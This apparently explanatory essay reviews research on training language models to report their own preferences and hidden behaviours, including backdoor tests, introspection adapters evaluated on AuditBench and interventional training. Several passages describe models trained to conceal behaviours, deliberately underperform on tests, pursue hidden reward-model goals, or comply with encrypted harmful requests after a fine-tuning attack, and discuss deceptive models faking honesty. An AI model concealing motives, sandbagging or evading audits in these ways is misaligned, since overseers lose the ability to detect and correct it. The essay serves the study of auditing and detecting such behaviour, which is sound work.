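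A language model processes text one layer at a time. When the researchers switched off the adapter's layers in sequence, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the late copy than in the early one. This suggests that the late copy's preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if the information is available early enough for later layers to put it into words. In Google's Gemma-4 31B, accurate reports also went with earlier storage, but they did not emerge after a delay.

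To test the idea, they used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which has 40 layers and had learned to choose well but not to report. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, the reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, report accuracy was around zero or negative, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer layers.

This is good evidence that it matters where a model stores its preferences. It doesn't show that choices and reports use the same representation, because a separate description might also be easier to use if it were stored in an early layer.

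For a more direct comparison, Atkinson and colleagues returned to the two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model. They trained a small extra adapter on each, teaching both copies the same new character from the same choices, and collected 32 such pairs. Both members of each pair chose well, with a correlation of at least .9, but only the one that started from the late copy could describe its preferences accurately.

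They then turned each extra adapter up gradually from off to fully on, and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the model's choices. They did the same for its reports. This gave every model two long lists of scores, which they compared using a measure called attribution similarity:

similarity = Σcᵢrᵢ / (√Σcᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

Here cᵢ is the importance of part i for choices and rᵢ is its importance for reports. The result is 1 if choosing and reporting rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. The 95% interval for the difference was .16 to .36. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 still mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices.

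These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices, the blocks of numbers that make it up, by their importance for one task. They then switched on only the top few and tested the model on the other task. If the matrices behind Macbeth's choices also produce the reports about him, a small number of them should restore much of the adapter's effect on those reports. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to restore the same share of the effect.

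The accurate reporters therefore probably weren't relying on an entirely separate stored description. Their choices and reports shared some machinery, which is evidence of grounding. But Shiller's explanation also predicts this overlap, since a model with a single picture of Macbeth would use it both to choose and to report. The experiment doesn't test Singh and colleagues' requirement that the model represent its own decision-making.

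Attribution similarity also can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, and some overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate but not grounded.

The comparison between groups has another weakness. All the accurate reporters started from the late copy and all the inaccurate ones from the early copy, so the groups also differed in how much earlier training they had received. The researchers did make one comparison within a single model, using the 100 original characters in the early copy. Attribution similarity tended to be higher for the characters that the model described more accurately, but the correlation was only .20 (95% interval .01 to .38). That accounts for about 4% of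 the variation, far too little to tell which of the model's reports to trust.

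## Training models to report on themselves, and what it could do for safety

Morris wants accurate self-reports mainly because they could make AI safer. Researchers usually study a language model by testing its behavior or examining the numbers inside it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues propose a third method, "just asking", which is how people usually find out about each other's motives.

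A model that accurately reported on itself might reveal a dangerous motive, such as a desire for power. Its reports could also help people decide when to trust an output. For example, if a model recommended rejecting a loan and reported that the applicant's name had influenced it, the bank would know to ignore the recommendation. Researchers could also treat a model's reports as hypotheses and test them, which requires the least accuracy of the three uses. A correlation of .5 between reported and learned weights is high enough to suggest what to test, but too low to establish that a model doesn't seek power.

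Plunkett and colleagues also hope to improve the reasoning that some models write out before answering. This reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer. Developers could train it directly, but many researchers think this is unsafe because a model might learn to keep its bad intentions out of it. Plunkett and colleagues instead suggest training models to describe their decisions accurately in separate tasks, hoping this will also make their written reasoning more honest. They haven't tested this, and using separate tasks might not fully avoid the risk of models hiding bad intentions, since a model could still learn what kinds of self-description its trainers want.

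Morris's most speculative hope concerns AI sentience. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are currently very weak evidence of whether it has any, because it has learned from human writing about feelings and its developers have trained it to answer in particular ways. In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves accurately, so that their answers about experience might eventually count as evidence. Morris says only that introspection training "may someday play a role" in this. Researchers can check a model's answers about condos, but they have no comparable way to check its answers about sentience.

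### The backdoor test

Morris received his ACX grant partly to find out whether models observe their decisions as they make them or repeat stored self-knowledge. In his Manifund proposal, he plans to use backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Suppose Macbeth gives floor space a weight of +80, and a trigger word reverses this to −80. When the trigger is present, the model should report about −80 if it reads the weight from its decision process, but still +80 if it repeats a stored fact about Macbeth.

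A report of −80 wouldn't settle the matter, however, because the training that creates the backdoor might also teach the model, as a separate fact, that the trigger reverses its preferences, which would be causal bypassing again. Researchers could make the test stricter by training the reversal on some kinds of choice and seeing where else it spreads. If it spread to choices about hotels but not vacuum cleaners, a report based on a general stored rule would be wrong about vacuum cleaners, whereas a grounded report would be right about both.

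Morris already had "one small working prototype" of the backdoor test when he applied for the grant. He expected the money to cover computing costs for six to eight months, enough for one or two versions of each planned experiment. As of December 2026, he does not appear to have published any results from the test. The closest published follow-up is Atkinson and colleagues' work on Qwen models, which did not use triggers. Plunkett was a co-author, but Morris was not.

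The proposal also contains four ideas for training models to report on themselves more broadly:

- Instil other measurable traits, such as how much a model dislikes risk or prefers rewards now to rewards later, and train it to report them.
- Measure a model's existing habits in a much wider range of situations, and train it to predict them.
- Give a model problems that it can solve in only a few ways, such as mazes, work out from its behaviour which way it used, and train it to name that method.
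- Change a model's internal state directly, as Lindsey did with concept injection, and train it to report the change.

Other researchers have since tried methods close to several of these.

### Getting models to state hidden behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report a much wider range of behaviours than preferences between consumer goods. They built nearly 700 fine-tuned models with known behaviours, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. One model introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, another played down fire risks, and a third always chose the cheapest home.

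They then trained a single adapter across many of these models at once. With the adapter attached, each model had to describe its own behaviour when asked a general question, such as whether it did anything unusual. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The adapter could not succeed by memorising one answer, because the same question had a different correct answer in each model.

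The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. The models had also been trained not to admit these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 59% of attempts when the investigator could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined the model's internals. Asking a model about itself, after some training, can therefore compete with the other two routes, although the lead is modest and ten guesses is a generous number.

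The adapter also helped expose an attack on the fine-tuning services that AI companies sell. The researchers trained nine models on encrypted examples to comply with encrypted harmful requests. An AI system that summarised the models' self-reports identified the loss of safeguards in 57.8% of attempts, although the reports never mentioned the encryption.

The adapter was less successful at revealing a motive. One model had learned 52 behaviours that all served a hidden goal of getting high scores from a reward model, the automated judge that developers use in training. The model reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get a high score. The adapter was trained on models with a single behaviour to report, so it may not have learned to look for a purpose behind several of them. Still, an auditor worried about power-seeking would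 most want to know the purpose.

Shenoy and colleagues say that the adapter also often makes up behaviours when a model has none to report. They tried it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately on tests. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from these models, but also in 15.8% of responses from models that weren't underperforming. One such report is a reason to investigate a model, but it's poor evidence that the model is deliberately underperforming.

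More varied training helped, as Morris expected. In experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, expanding the training from one category of behaviour to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from the training categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10% with five, then levelled off.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out knowledge the models already have. Even a single fixed pattern added to a model's activations worked reasonably well in place of the full adapter. But that knowledge could be cached, and these tests don't show whether the hidden behaviours caused the reports.

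### Do reports keep up when behaviour changes?

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behavior, which makes the explanations in the training data out of date. Belinda Li, who advocates this kind of training, lists this among its main unsolved problems in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). She and her collaborators then investigated it, and the result surprised them.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A". They recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint, then trained it to predict the change. They also penalised it for moving away from its original answers:

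training loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

A larger λ means a heavier penalty. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so the original explanations were now wrong for some questions. On new questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. It did so 82% of the time when judging people's conduct in Reddit stories and 63% of the time when deciding whether to refuse requests.

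This worked only with the penalty. Without it, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the new one. The training explanations apparently need to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. When the researchers kept updating them so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, the model's own explanations followed that behaviour if the share was at least 70%, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. The share that matches may not be the only factor, since some results from varying the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) didn't fit this pattern.

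Guo and colleagues also taught the model to answer nonsense questions, without giving it any explanations of those answers. For 90.5% of the questions, it then correctly predicted how removing the hint would affect its answer. A version without the nonsense training predicted these effects no better than chance.

This is close to what Morris hoped to see in the backdoor test, because the model's reports changed along with its behaviour. But a backdoor would change the model's preferences from one prompt to the next, whereas these changes came from further training, which could have updated a stored description at the same time. Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence from copying activations between prompts. The changes that most affected the model's answers also tended to affect its explanations, with a correlation of .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty.

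One way a model could do this is self-simulation, in which it works out internally how it would answer and reports the result. Singh and colleagues point out that this could give a model privileged access without any representation of its own processing. Self-simulation would still be useful for detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer, but less useful for finding a motive, because a model can work out what it would do without identifying the reason.

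To reduce the causal bypassing they had found after ordinary fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues altered the model's internal signals during training, which is close to Morris's fourth idea. In what they call interventional training, they replace a signal with a random value while the model processes a text, then train the model to report the new value. If a neuron's activity would normally be 0.3 and the researchers set it to 2, the correct report is 2, which the model can't infer from the text. They also train the model to report unaltered signals.

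Interventional training made reports of altered signals much more accurate, especially for signals in the middle layers, without making reports of natural signals worse. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, than on English Wikipedia. This supports Morris and Plunkett's argument that grounded reports should generalize better to unfamiliar situations.

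The main experiments used small models of one or two billion parameters, and the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. Applying the method to motives would be harder. Tang and colleagues could alter a neuron because they knew where it was, but nobody knows which numbers in a model to change in order to alter a desire for power.

### Would an outsider do as well?

The GPT-4o preference study did not compare the model with an observer that had the same evidence. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a different kind of self-report.

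They started with odd behaviour on realistic prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave the wrong range for a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator proposed that the input names, "max" and "min", were causing the error. When the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

The researchers ran thousands of investigations like this and used the results to train models to predict their own behaviour. A model saw its earlier answer and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to say whether the change would alter that answer. Training improved predictions about new behaviours, prompts from a different source, and planted hints, which the training had not targeted. The method resembles Morris's idea of training on a model's existing habits, and the improvement generalised further than his team had shown with consumer choices.

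For the observer comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no evidence of privileged access. Claude Opus 4.8, which had none of this training, did about as well as the self-trained models just by reading the same conversations.

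Guo and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, but the training data differed. Karvonen and colleagues gave both models up-to-date information about the target, so the observer had as much to learn from as the target did. In the hint study, the examples described old behaviour, so an observer relying on them could not have learned what had changed. Self-knowledge may therefore be most useful when a model has changed since anyone last examined it. Even then, an observer who could run the model would only need to remove the hint and see what happened.

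Morris wants models to explain themselves in their own words, not just answer yes or no. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to do this, the results were mixed. A 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy at attributing its answers to planted hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. For other behaviours, the explanations helped weaker AI systems predict what the model would do but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

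A model's self-reports can be less accurate than guessing. In the work by Atkinson and colleagues, the Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with the weights behind their choices.

Tools that read a model's activations are an alternative to asking the model about itself, but they have problems too. Karvonen and colleagues tried three that had all helped in earlier tests on models with implanted behaviours. None helped an AI system predict the effects of changing a prompt any better than reading the conversation alone did.

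### Deception, and the distance from condos to motives

A model already deceiving its developers could fake honesty during introspection training. Morris and his co-authors concede that their approach wouldn't help in that case. They hope to use it earlier, as one part of safety training that makes deception less likely to develop.

Introspection adapters partly avoid the problem. The model under investigation doesn't have to take part in the adapter's training, so it can't fake honesty there. But the adapter is trained on versions of the same original model, and if that original were already deceptive, the deception would be present in all of them.

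Shenoy and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by training adapters on two models that already had a hidden behaviour. The method still worked, but the models stated those behaviours in only 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviours after training the adapter. These models had only learned to keep a secret and weren't known to be scheming against the training itself.

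Tang and colleagues warn that introspective awareness might also be a precursor to deception. A model that can identify which of its motives would alarm its developers could hide them more easily.

Another objection is that choosing condos has little to do with dangerous motives. Plunkett and colleagues chose attribute weights because these are easy to measure, and Morris planned to move on to decisions that matter more for safety. The adapter results show that reporting can carry over from harmless quirks to more serious behaviours. But researchers had implanted those behaviours, so they knew which reports were correct. They don't know which dangerous motives a model might develop by itself, so they can't train it on correct reports of them.

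For many purposes, a model's report about itself is useful even if the model is repeating a stored fact rather than introspecting. If a model reports that it favours Russia's interests, an auditor can check by asking it questions about Russia.

That defence is weaker for a motive that would affect behaviour only in a situation that hasn't arisen, such as a chance to escape human oversight. The auditor can't wait and see, and a stored fact might not describe what the model would do. To rely on the report, the auditor would need evidence that the same kind of training produces grounded reports in cases where researchers can change the motive and check the report.
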